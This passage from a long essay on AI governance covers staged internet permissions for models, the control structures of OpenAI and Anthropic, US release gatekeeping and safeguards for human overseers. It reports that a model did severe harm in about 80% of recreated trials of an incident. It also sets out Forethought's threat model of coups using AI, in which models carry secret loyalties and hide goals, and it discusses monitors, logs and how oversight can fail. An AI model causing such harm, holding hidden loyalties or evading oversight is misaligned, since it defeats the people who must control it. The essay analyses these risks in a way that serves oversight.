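A uniform ban on live access has the advantage of not requiring anyone to judge a model's character first. It covers small models such as Haiku 4.5 and models too new to have a record. It also gives product teams less room to argue that their own models deserve an exception.

The alternative, letting each model earn access through good conduct, is fairer to a well-behaved model and allows more useful work, but it requires a long record of harmless tasks. A model could complete 3,000 tasks without harm and still cause harm in about 1,000 of the next million. Each new version would have to build all or most of that record again.

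Ordinary tasks may also never include the situation in which a model fails. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, most of which gave no sign of internet access, and found only four incidents as serious as the ones it reviewed. Yet when researchers recreated the circumstances of Mythos 5's incident, the model did severe harm about 80% of the time. A model can therefore have a long clean record and still fail very often in rare conditions, which for internet access include a task with no permitted solution.

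But a ban makes some of the missing evidence harder to get, because offline tests are less like real use and a model may detect the difference. Anthropic has stopped running some public evaluations and moved others offline, and OpenAI says that its new security requirements caused "great cost and delays" to research. Under the break-even rule, a ban is still justified for a model in development, which may not have finished its safety training and can often work from stored copies of web pages. The case for a total ban is weaker after release, when browsing is much of what customers are paying for and the model runs with additional safeguards.

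Developers could combine the two approaches by dividing internet access into smaller permissions. A new version would start with stored pages, then read live pages from an approved list, and later submit forms on sites whose owners had agreed to take part. Each step would require tests designed for that version and monitoring that had already caught planted examples of misconduct. Good results from earlier versions might shorten the tests for reading, where mistakes usually do little harm. The new version would have to pass all the tests before submitting forms or running code on other people's computers, and that permission would lapse when the next version replaced it.

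## OpenAI's board and Anthropic's trust

The people who run an AI company decide which permissions its models get, who reviews those permissions and whether anyone acts on the review. If those people are knaves, every safeguard they administer is in doubt. OpenAI and Anthropic have each given a separate body the power to choose and remove directors, so that the chief executive does not have final authority. An earlier version of this arrangement failed its first serious test at OpenAI in November 2023, when the board removed Sam Altman as chief executive and he returned within a week.

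### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In 2023, the board of a non-profit controlled OpenAI's business, and investors had no vote on the board's members. On 17 November, the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four days later, he was returning to his job and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026).

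The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and no court or shareholder vote overturned its decision. But nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor, according to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026). If they had left, the board would have controlled a company with almost no staff, and Microsoft would have employed the people who knew how to build the models. Investors also pressed for Altman's return, and OpenAI needed their money.

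In Hume's account, the House of Commons had the legal power to take over the government, but its members' private interests kept them from using it. OpenAI's directors also had a legal power, but other people's interests prevented them from using it. Many employees were loyal to Altman and had a financial stake in the company, so they would have lost a lot of money if it collapsed.

The reason for Altman's dismissal affects how much we can learn from it. Gioino attributes it partly to safety concerns, but an independent review found that it resulted from a breakdown in trust between Altman and the board. Staff who united behind a popular chief executive might not unite behind the release of a particular model. The board went straight to its heaviest sanction. Under the enforcement pyramid that Pettit borrowed, it would have had milder steps to try first, such as delaying a product, which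 would have given employees less reason to revolt.

### Control of OpenAI since October 2025

In October 2025, OpenAI reorganised its business as a *public benefit corporation*, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the company and can appoint and remove all its directors. An agreement with California's attorney general confirms that power.

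The agreement also provides the milder step that was missing in 2023. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures and halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. In ordinary cases, an internal group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, and Altman or someone he designates decides whether those safeguards are good enough, after which the committee can intervene.

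The guardian's motive is more doubtful. Madison wanted each department to have a will of its own, but most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. If one of them objected as a guardian, he would be opposing a decision he had helped to make or supervise. If halting a release cut the company's value by $10 billion, the Foundation would also lose $2.6 billion that it could have spent on charitable work. Ellen Aprill, an expert on non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

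OpenAI has partly separated the two bodies. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined that board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. Aprill thinks the settlement protects the public better than earlier proposals, which would have left the non-profit mainly giving out grants. She also warns that outsiders can't easily tell how well it works, because OpenAI has to publish very little about its governance.

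### Anthropic's trustees

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. This form lets its directors put safety ahead of profit without fear that investors will sue them, but it does not ensure that they will want to. Anthropic relies on its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it created in 2023, to do that.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, describes the Trust as an independent body of "financially disinterested trustees". The Trust holds a single Class T share, which has no economic value but lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors (four of seven).

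The Trust has five seats, one of which was vacant in late October. Its chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. None of the four is known mainly for work on AI safety, although Anthropic lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise it wants. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz calls the Trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

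Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic, and each serves one-year terms. The founders helped select the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law professor quoted by Stokel-Walker, calls the choice of five people for this job "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The trust therefore relies mainly on screening, as Pettit would advise, but the company that the trustees are supposed to restrain has a say in who is chosen.

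*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, under the prospectus, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says the Trust can stop company decisions. Both accounts can be true if the Trust stops a decision through the directors it elects. Trustees who opposed a model's release would have to persuade those directors or replace them, and the directors would then have to overrule the chief executive. Frazier found nothing in the prospectus that explicitly requires management to refer such a release to the board.

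The trustees do get some warning of major events. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous review of the company's charter as it stood in early October, found that Anthropic had to notify the Trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

### Who can overrule the Trust

In September, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic's founders would get extra votes, and the prospectus confirms this. The seven founders jointly own a company that holds a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the three directors whom the Trust does not choose.

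A majority of the founders decides how to cast the share's votes, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, therefore needs three of his co-founders to agree with him. Without a majority, the votes split in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. The founders' control ends once fewer than three of them have belonged to the holding company for 90 days, as Lichtenberg explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

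Four of the seven seats would normally give the Trust control of the board, but its hold on one of the four is weaker. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese report based on TechCrunch's coverage, when the trustees choose a director for that designated seat, or remove that director without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the decision to a vote of Anthropic's employees.

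| Seats on Anthropic's board | Who fills them |
|---|---|
| Three | Shareholders, with the founders casting 50.1% of the votes |
| Three | The Trust |
| One | The Trust, or the employees if the nominating committee refuses the Trust's choice |

The founders and employees could thus deny the Trust a dependable majority without abolishing it. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the nominating committee includes Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister. Anthropic's employees might side with the trustees, but OpenAI's sided overwhelmingly with their chief executive in 2023.

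Shareholders may also be able to change or end the Trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quotes the lawyers who drafted the Trust, who called this power a "failsafe" against the trustees. The reported requirement of 85% of shareholder votes comes from rules that predate the listing. Longterm Wiki finds that the general threshold rose to 85% after November 2024, with a separate threshold of 75% for the founders' voting stock. loops found no such power in the October charter and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

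The cover of the prospectus confirms that the founders have 50.1% of the votes but does not mention the 85% threshold, so that threshold is a weak basis for judging the Trust today. If it still applied and counted the founders' special share, no one could reach it without the founders, because all the other shareholders together have only 49.9% of the votes. Removing the Trust's guardians would then require the support of the founders, the people the guardians are meant to check.

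### Means and motives

*Federalist 51* says a guardian needs both the means to resist and a personal motive to do so. OpenAI's directors clearly had a motive in 2023, since they acted, but they lacked the practical means to hold out. Anthropic's trustees have substantial legal means but little personal stake in using them.

The trustees own no shares in Anthropic, so a higher share price does not enrich them and the company can't easily buy their consent. But they lose no money if the company behaves recklessly. The founders own about 240 million shares each. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters expected, each holding would be worth roughly $20 billion, or about $4 billion after the 80% that the founders have pledged to give away. The founders may care about safety as much as any trustee, but they would have far stronger financial motives in a dispute.

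A trustee fights if *pv* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the chance of winning, *v* is the value the trustee puts on preventing the harm, and *c* is the value the trustee puts on the time and friendships lost in the quarrel. If *v* is 20 and *c* is 5, the chance of winning must be above 25%. If the founders could undo half of the trustees' victories, it would have to be above 50%, so limiting the trustees' power also gives them less reason to fight.

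A director resigned from one of the Trust's seats on the board in May, and the Trust had still not filled it in late October. The vacancy left three Trust directors and three elected by other shareholders, and under the charter in force in early October the chief executive broke ties. By leaving the seat empty, the trustees gave the casting vote to the person they most needed to be able to overrule. They may have had an ordinary reason, such as a long search for a suitable director, but a body anxious to protect its power would have filled the seat sooner.

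Hamilton counted on publicity to restrain presidents, and Anthropic could use it to restrain its trustees. It could publish the trust agreement and, before releasing a much more capable model, require each trustee to explain publicly in writing why they support or oppose the release. A trustee who approved a disastrous release would then lose some of their reputation, which matters to people this prominent. The company would also find it harder to ignore a public objection.

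The trustees' motives will matter more as the founders leave. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic when the Class F share lapses. The company will also divide its board into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which would slow down anyone trying to take it over by buying shares. By then, the trustees will be successors nobody has chosen yet, so Hume's doubt about who will hold an office next applies to them too.

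### The Ben & Jerry's precedent

Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, doubt that guardians who can override investors help even the mission they protect. According to Gioino's account of their 2026 paper, *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter count only three companies that have given guardians this power: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

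When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted a board of independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021, the directors announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Boycotts followed, and seven American states sold almost $1 billion of pension-fund holdings in Unilever. In 2022, Unilever overrode the directors and gave the Israeli company permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls. Unilever later spun off its ice-cream businesses.

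Unilever's market value fell by more than $20 billion in the months after the announcement. The dispute probably explains only part of that fall, since Unilever's shares also dropped sharply in January 2022 when investors disliked its bid for GlaxoSmithKline's consumer health business.

Fried sees the same pattern at OpenAI. The directors thought Altman could not be trusted to run a safe company. They tried to remove him, but he ended up in charge and they left the board. Fried thinks the Foundation's directors are no more constrained now than the old board was, though he doesn't expect them to do anything drastic soon. He also suggests OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to loosen the 2025 agreement if it made a public share sale difficult.

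Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's structure because a large majority of investors could end the Trust. Fried says this constrains the guardians, who will "back off" if investors strongly dislike their plans. The prospectus, filed almost five months after Gioino's article, makes it less likely that ordinary investors will constrain the guardians in this way. Lichtenberg reports Anthropic's warning that public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. If the founders' share counts towards an override, Wall Street can veto the guardians' plans only if the founders agree.

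The argument also holds only if guardians who back off have done their job well enough. That may be true in a dispute over ice cream, where everyone can try again after a compromise. But investors would object most to halting a very profitable model, and some very profitable models may also be very dangerous. If releasing a model could be catastrophic, guardians who yield under pressure fail when the company most needs them.

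Three companies are also too few to show that guardians usually fail, and successes are harder to see than failures. Any disputes between Unilever and the independent directors stayed private for two decades, and the directors may have won some of them. Fried does not call Anthropic's structure a success yet, and thinks it would need to work for 10 or 15 years before others copied it. He also points out that getting the Trust's agreement can slow decisions in a fast-moving business, even when the trustees act wisely.

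### When nobody is left to refuse

In 2023, OpenAI's employees defeated its board by threatening to leave. The same threat can restrain a chief executive, who needs people to carry out orders. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this restraint and let a very small group seize control of a country. By advanced AI, they mean AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers. They identify three new risk factors.

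The most basic risk is that leaders could replace people with AI systems loyal only to them. Even a dictator needs soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom may refuse an order, resign or warn others. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an AI company builds a system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits too, but managers argue that these would harm productivity. The system will then carry out a legal but unethical order that the engineers might have refused.

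AI systems could also have secret loyalties. A chief executive whose staff were mostly obedient AI systems could tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation could do the same to its successors, until a government or army was using systems that served him while appearing to serve the public. Researchers have already built models that hide a goal until they get a chance to act on it.

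Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to the most capable systems. A company that used AI to speed up its own research might move far ahead of its rivals, and its leaders could keep the best models for themselves. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that building AI that improves AI is the core of its business plan. If he is right, at least one leading company intends to do the kind of research that concerns Forethought.

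An example with invented figures shows how much protection a human workforce gives. A plot needs 100 people, each with an independent 5% chance of refusing and exposing it. The chance that nobody does is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If AI that always obeys does the work of 95 of them, only five people can refuse, and the chance that nobody exposes the plot rises to about 77%.

The AI systems might refuse too, but if they are all copies of one model, they will probably make the same choice, so they count as roughly one additional person. That model would have to refuse and expose the plot more than 99% of the time to replace the protection that the 95 people gave. This calculation overstates the protection people gave, because their refusals are not independent either. Colleagues reassure one another, as Hume observed of parties, and a leader can recruit people who are unlikely to object.

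Forethought's researchers propose that developers write rules against helping with coups into the documents that define how a model should behave, and have independent groups test whether the model follows them. Claude's constitution already tells the model to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. The researchers also propose that developers examine models, their training data and their training code for secret loyalties, and make security strong enough to stop even senior executives from using a model without its safeguards.

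The rules depend on the model's motives, and a chief executive who could retrain the model alone could remove its refusals. The rules therefore need the security measure, which limits what a knavish executive can do. A company might require several people from different departments to approve any change to a model's training. This would slow research, and the approvers would have to remain human and be free to say no.

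They also want developers to share their most capable systems with several independent parties, so that no small group has them to itself. This is close to Madison's plan of setting one ambition against another. But wider sharing creates more opportunities for theft and reckless use, which is why Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview. Developers could reduce this conflict by giving access to a legislature's experts or independent auditors instead of the public.

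The three researchers concede that a powerful leader might remove many of these safeguards before seizing power. But they argue that a leader can't remove all of them alone, and that one who never sees a clear opportunity to seize power may never think of doing so. Leaders also have a selfish reason to support the safeguards now, while none of them knows who would win. This check depends on self-interest, so it weakens once one company is far enough ahead to expect to win.

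### METR's reviews and the redacted evidence

Boards and trustees need information from sources other than the executives they oversee. METR, which investigated the Hugging Face break-in, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research.

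In the published version, Anthropic left out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers speed up. That reason is plausible, because a detailed account of what makes research faster would be useful to a rival. But a company with something to hide could give the same reason. Only METR and Anthropic have seen the evidence, so readers can't tell the difference and have to rely on METR's judgment.

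METR used its access to criticise Anthropic, concluding in a separate review that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold in its own safety policy for progress accelerated by AI. It said it based this on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. METR's criticism may have prompted the announcement, but Anthropic also had a financial reason to be accurate, because it was about to sell shares and US law lets investors sue over misleading statements in a prospectus.

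METR can publish an unfavourable conclusion, which gives it some means to resist, and its reputation for independence gives it a motive. But it cannot stop a release, and Anthropic can decline to invite it again. An evaluator who needs the company's permission for the next review may soften the current one. The arrangement would be stronger if someone other than the company, such as a government office or an arbitrator bound to secrecy, decided which redactions are necessary.

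### Three state laws

State laws now require developers to disclose some of what they used to disclose voluntarily. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the main provisions.

| Law | In force from | Main requirements for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, respect protections for whistleblowers |
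| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Undergo annual independent audits, starting in 2028 |

New York's deadline is stricter, but no reporting deadline helps much before a company notices the incident. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in would have met either deadline, because nearly all the delay came before the company linked the attack to its own agents.

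New York applies its requirements to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and can fine them up to $1 million for a first violation. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz, so the maximum fine would equal about eight minutes of its revenue. A selfish company could treat the fine as a price, as the Haifa parents may have done. The publicity would probably cost it more, especially if customers or insurers saw the violation as a sign of wider carelessness.

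Illinois comes closest to solving the problem that METR faced, because its audits do not depend on an invitation. Their value will depend on whether auditors can choose what to examine and publish what they find. If each developer chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor will have a financial reason to please the developer. A regulator could reduce that incentive by assigning the auditors and paying them from a common fee.

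California's whistleblower protection addresses Forethought's concern most directly, because it makes refusing and reporting less dangerous for employees. But it can't help where a company has already replaced those employees with AI. As developers automate more of their research, they would need to keep people in positions where they could notice a secret change to a model's training, and give them a way to report it outside the company.

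## The US government as gatekeeper and user

State regulators and auditors can check the people who run AI companies, but officials can misuse power too. In 2026 the US government began to influence when companies released their strongest models and who could use them first. It also buys those models for military work. In both roles, the knave could be an official who wants to help friends, hurt critics or stay in office.

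### The June executive order

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking abilities. The director consults other officials but does not need their agreement.

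The order also gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer could ask whether an unreleased model was covered, let the government use it for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" received it, and work with the government to choose those partners.

The president added that nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory licence for new models. This assurance is weaker than it looks, because another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers, such as the Commerce Department's power to control exports, and a third denies everyone any right to enforce the order in court.

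Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal institute, described the measure as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5, but Anthropic had to withdraw both models from everyone. Brian Egan, a former legal adviser at the State Department, called the controls "unprecedented" (Egan, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, 2026). Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced on 26 June that the department had cleared Mythos 5 for a small set of organisations. Both models became available again on 1 July.

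On 26 June, at the government's request but without an order, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Sam Altman called this "bad news". The company objected to making the process a default, but it waited until July, when the administration reportedly approved a broad launch.

Adam Conner of the left-leaning Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the administration's steps together amount to licensing, though no single step does. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reaches the same conclusion.

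Just Security, a law journal, argued that courts would quickly stop a permit system that had no basis in statute. But courts act only when someone sues, and a company may find it cheaper to comply. If a new model would earn $50 million a day and a lawsuit would take 60 days, even a company certain of winning would lose $3 billion in sales while it waited, so it would do better to accept any condition that cost less. An official could therefore win large concessions just by asking, without issuing an order that a judge could review.

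### The secret framework

The administration finished the framework around the start of August but did not publish it, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, Conner's Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions* (2026), listed what outsiders still did not know, including which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

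Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued for them. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the government's letter of 30 October. The government had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld every page:

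- One record is the framework itself, which is seven pages long.
- Another is a draft executive order from May, which the government identified as its record on the legal authority for the scheme.
- The other 28 are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could use a covered model before its release.

The government cited national security, commercial confidentiality and legal privilege, among other grounds for secrecy. Some of it is reasonable. A published hacking test would show foreign governments what the NSA looks for, and a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold. Neither reason justifies hiding who makes the decisions, how long they may take or what law permits them. The government also says that it drew the partners' names from companies' confidential customer lists. Withholding the names protects those companies, but it would also conceal any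 favouritism.

The secrecy affects developers unequally. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large companies have read the rules, while the government largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Fortune (2026) found critics who rarely agree about regulation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for enforceable AI rules, objected that a rulebook cannot protect the public if only technology companies know its contents. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, expected something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the previous administration's policy.

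### What a self-interested official could do

An official with this much discretion could favour a firm. Conner imagines a president who delays one company's model while approving a rival's, perhaps a rival in which his family has invested. He also imagines the government naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. Under the present rules, the public might never learn of either decision.

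An official could also punish a critic. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court when the Commerce Department acted against its models, so the controls looked like revenge to some people. The evidence is mixed. The government lifted the controls after 19 days, and it also restricted OpenAI, with which it had no similar dispute. Conner allows that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But without published criteria or reasons, an honest official cannot prove that he was not retaliating.

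The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, worries that an official could begin with conditions that serve the public, such as better safeguards, and later demand changes to what a model tells people about politics. A company with billions of dollars in sales awaiting the official's approval would find it hard to refuse.

Finally, an official could keep a model's abilities for the state. The NSA both protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones. A model that finds unknown flaws would help with both, but a flaw is useful for spying only until someone repairs it. The director who decides which models are covered therefore works for an agency that could benefit from getting them first. The order calls for limits on how the government uses a model during the early-access period, but any limits are in the unpublished framework.

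The government could reduce this conflict by having a civilian agency decide which models are covered while the NSA supplies only the test results. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, now before Congress, would put oversight of the strongest models under civilian leadership. Moving the decision would limit what the NSA could do for its own benefit, though the civilian agency would still depend on the NSA's account of the results.

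### Urgent dangers and Anthropic's bill

Officials need some discretion because rules that bind them may also stop them from acting in time. When Anthropic announced the hacking abilities of Mythos Preview in April, Congress had not passed a law designed for such a model. A later model might pose a danger that nobody has thought to address in law, and its users could save working attacks within hours of its release.

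Conner accepts this argument. He would let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticised the June controls as arbitrary, but noted that Anthropic also wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases.

In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Model evaluators would not need a licence, and the bill would override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Anthropic conceded that the wording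 on state laws was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

The bill guards against a knavish official, but Anthropic wrote it and would benefit from it. The requirement to show an imminent catastrophe is also very hard to meet. If experts estimated a 5% chance that a new model would enable a catastrophic attack within a year, most people would want the government to stop the release, but a judge might not call that risk imminent.

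Invented figures help to compare the bill with Conner's temporary power. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of creating a real emergency, and each day of delay then does 100 units of harm. Also suppose there is a 10% chance that an official blocks a harmless model for selfish reasons, which does 1 unit of harm a day. Assume a court takes 10 days to decide, and that without review the official would keep a selfish block in place for 180 days.

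| Rule | Expected loss from delay in an emergency | Expected loss from abuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A court must approve the block first | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| An official may block a model for as long as he likes | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| An official may block a model for 10 days, then needs a court's approval | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The temporary power does best because the official can act at once but cannot keep a bad decision in place. But judges often defer to the executive in a crisis, and if they wrongly extended half of the selfish blocks to 180 days, the total in the last row would rise to 9.5. An official could also issue one temporary block after another, so the law would have to require new evidence each time.

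Anthropic's bill does better in the comparison if courts act quickly. A ruling within a day would reduce the loss in the first row to 2. The bill's main weakness is therefore the standard of proof, which Congress could lower while still requiring the government to go to court.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The government has also argued with Anthropic over how it may use Claude. The US military reportedly used Claude in the raid on Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and to help with targeting in the war with Iran, according to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*. Anthropic's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose.

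Anthropic refused in February, and the Pentagon moved to designate the company a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers whose products an enemy might sabotage. OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work about a day later. Anthropic sued, and in March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered Anthropic's challenge. The administration was still defending its position in federal court in August, according to the Center for American Progress.

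The Pentagon's case rests on democracy and reliability. Voters can remove a president but have no say in who runs Anthropic. If every supplier could set its own terms, a few executives would make military policy. Commanders also need to know that a supplier will not withdraw a tool during an operation because it disagrees with the purpose. The company may also be the knave, using talk of safety to get a better contract.

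The first argument for Anthropic's side is that a business is ordinarily free to decide what it sells. A developer also knows more than its customers about where its model is unreliable, which matters a great deal if the model is choosing whom to kill. And a promise to stay within the law gives little protection where the law sets few limits. Forethought points out that only a Defense Department directive governs autonomous weapons and that the department could rescind it at any time. Surveillance law also has gaps, including one that lets agencies buy personal data from brokers. AI makes that gap more serious because it can analyse far more data than human staff could read.

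An elected government has a better claim than its suppliers to decide how its armed forces fight. But Congress is part of that government and can set limits that the Pentagon could not waive for its own convenience. Until it does, a supplier's refusal is one of the few outside checks, and it is weak because a rival can take the contract. The supplier may not even know whether the government is obeying its terms, because government contracts often forbid suppliers to keep any data.

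The Pentagon could have protected its freedom of action by ending the contract and buying from someone else. The designation went further by threatening Anthropic's business with other defence contractors and giving every other supplier a reason not to refuse the Pentagon. A designer who worries about knaves in government should separate the power to choose suppliers from the power to punish them.

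### Forethought's proposals for government use

In the same article, Forethought also warns about governments replacing people who might refuse an order. In 2024, several South Korean commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis, which probably prevented something worse. Unlike a company, a government already has an army, police and the legal right to use them.

Some of Forethought's proposals would limit what officials can do with AI. Congress could cap the amount of autonomous force that one person may command, require several people to authorise its use, or restrict weapons to certain places. It could also require *law-following AI*, meaning models trained to obey the law and not only their instructions.

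The other proposals would help outsiders find abuses. Agencies would log their use of AI and treat the logs as federal records. Automated systems would flag suspicious activity to a court or a congressional committee. Whistleblowers in national security could speak to Congress. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, would get more capacity to examine how agencies use AI.

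The caps are the strongest of these ideas because they do not depend on a commander's motives, as long as the commander cannot change the software. Law-following AI is more doubtful because someone has to tell the model what the law permits, and in practice that may be the government's own lawyers. The withheld draft order includes a discussion of legal authority with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, so the public cannot check the lawyers' reasoning about the framework. A model that followed a secret and mistaken legal opinion would carry out an unlawful order while appearing to obey the law.

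Logs raise a similar problem, because an official who controls them can delete or classify the damaging ones. If each log went automatically to another branch of government, the official would need accomplices there to hide anything.

The other branch would then need enough staff to read what it received. Suppose an agency's models take a million actions a day, of which 10 are unlawful. If an automated system flags 90% of the unlawful actions and 0.1% of the lawful ones, it will send about 1,009 alerts a day, and only nine will be real. Twenty reviewers could cover these by checking about 50 each. At that rate, a committee with two reviewers would miss most of the real ones, so the rest of the plan depends on the extra capacity for audits.

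Forethought concedes that some of its rules could slow the government's adoption of AI, and it takes seriously the risk of falling behind foreign rivals. It therefore prefers safeguards that barely reduce capability. Logging is one, but requiring several people to authorise each use of force could be dangerous when an attack leaves only seconds to respond. Congress could apply the authorisation rule to domestic operations, where a few minutes' delay usually matters less and the temptation to use force against political opponents is greater.

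### Laux's principles for human overseers

Many of these safeguards depend on a person who supervises the AI or reviews its decisions afterwards. Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), asks what should happen if that person is incompetent or has bad incentives. Laux was writing about the European Union's AI Act before legislators had finalized it. The draft required "effective" human oversight of high-risk systems but gave little guidance on how to achieve it.

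Overseers often fall short without meaning harm. People may trust a computer's advice too readily, or reject it even when it is more accurate than they are. They also get tired and bored. An officer who approves every target a model suggests satisfies a rule requiring human approval but adds no protection.

Laux distinguishes overseers who help make a decision, such as a doctor using a diagnostic system, from those who review it later, such as an auditor. He then draws six principles from democratic theory, which has a long tradition of designing institutions on the assumption that officeholders may fail. He intended the principles for overseeing AI systems, mainly in the public sector, but they are also a useful test of how the US government decides on model releases.

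| Principle | What it asks for | The US executive order and framework |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | Reasons for the arrangement, and evidence that overseers do their job well | The government has withheld its record on legal authority |
| Periodical mandates | Rotation of auditors | The order has no expiry date |
| Collective decisions | More than one decision-maker | The NSA director decides after consulting others |
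| Limited powers | Separate bodies that check one another | The NSA runs the test and could gain from early access |
| Accountability in court | Appeals, complaints or claims for damages | The order creates no enforceable rights |
| Transparency | Public information about how oversight works | The framework is secret |

The US arrangement does badly on all six principles, but Laux warns that they can conflict. Rotating auditors makes it harder for a company to win them over, but it also removes people just as they have learned the job. Working in a group can correct one person's bias, but members can also talk each other into a worse mistake. The proposed AI Act required two people to confirm certain biometric identifications. Laux suggests adding a third if the aim is better judgment, because two people are almost always too few for their errors to cancel out.

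As a check on reviewers, Laux proposes having several reviewing bodies with similar technical skill, possibly in competition. Laux, too, warns that auditors may try to please clients to get repeat work, so competition could work if a public body assigned the cases. For classified models, very few organisations would have both the clearance and the expertise, so there may be no real choice of reviewers.

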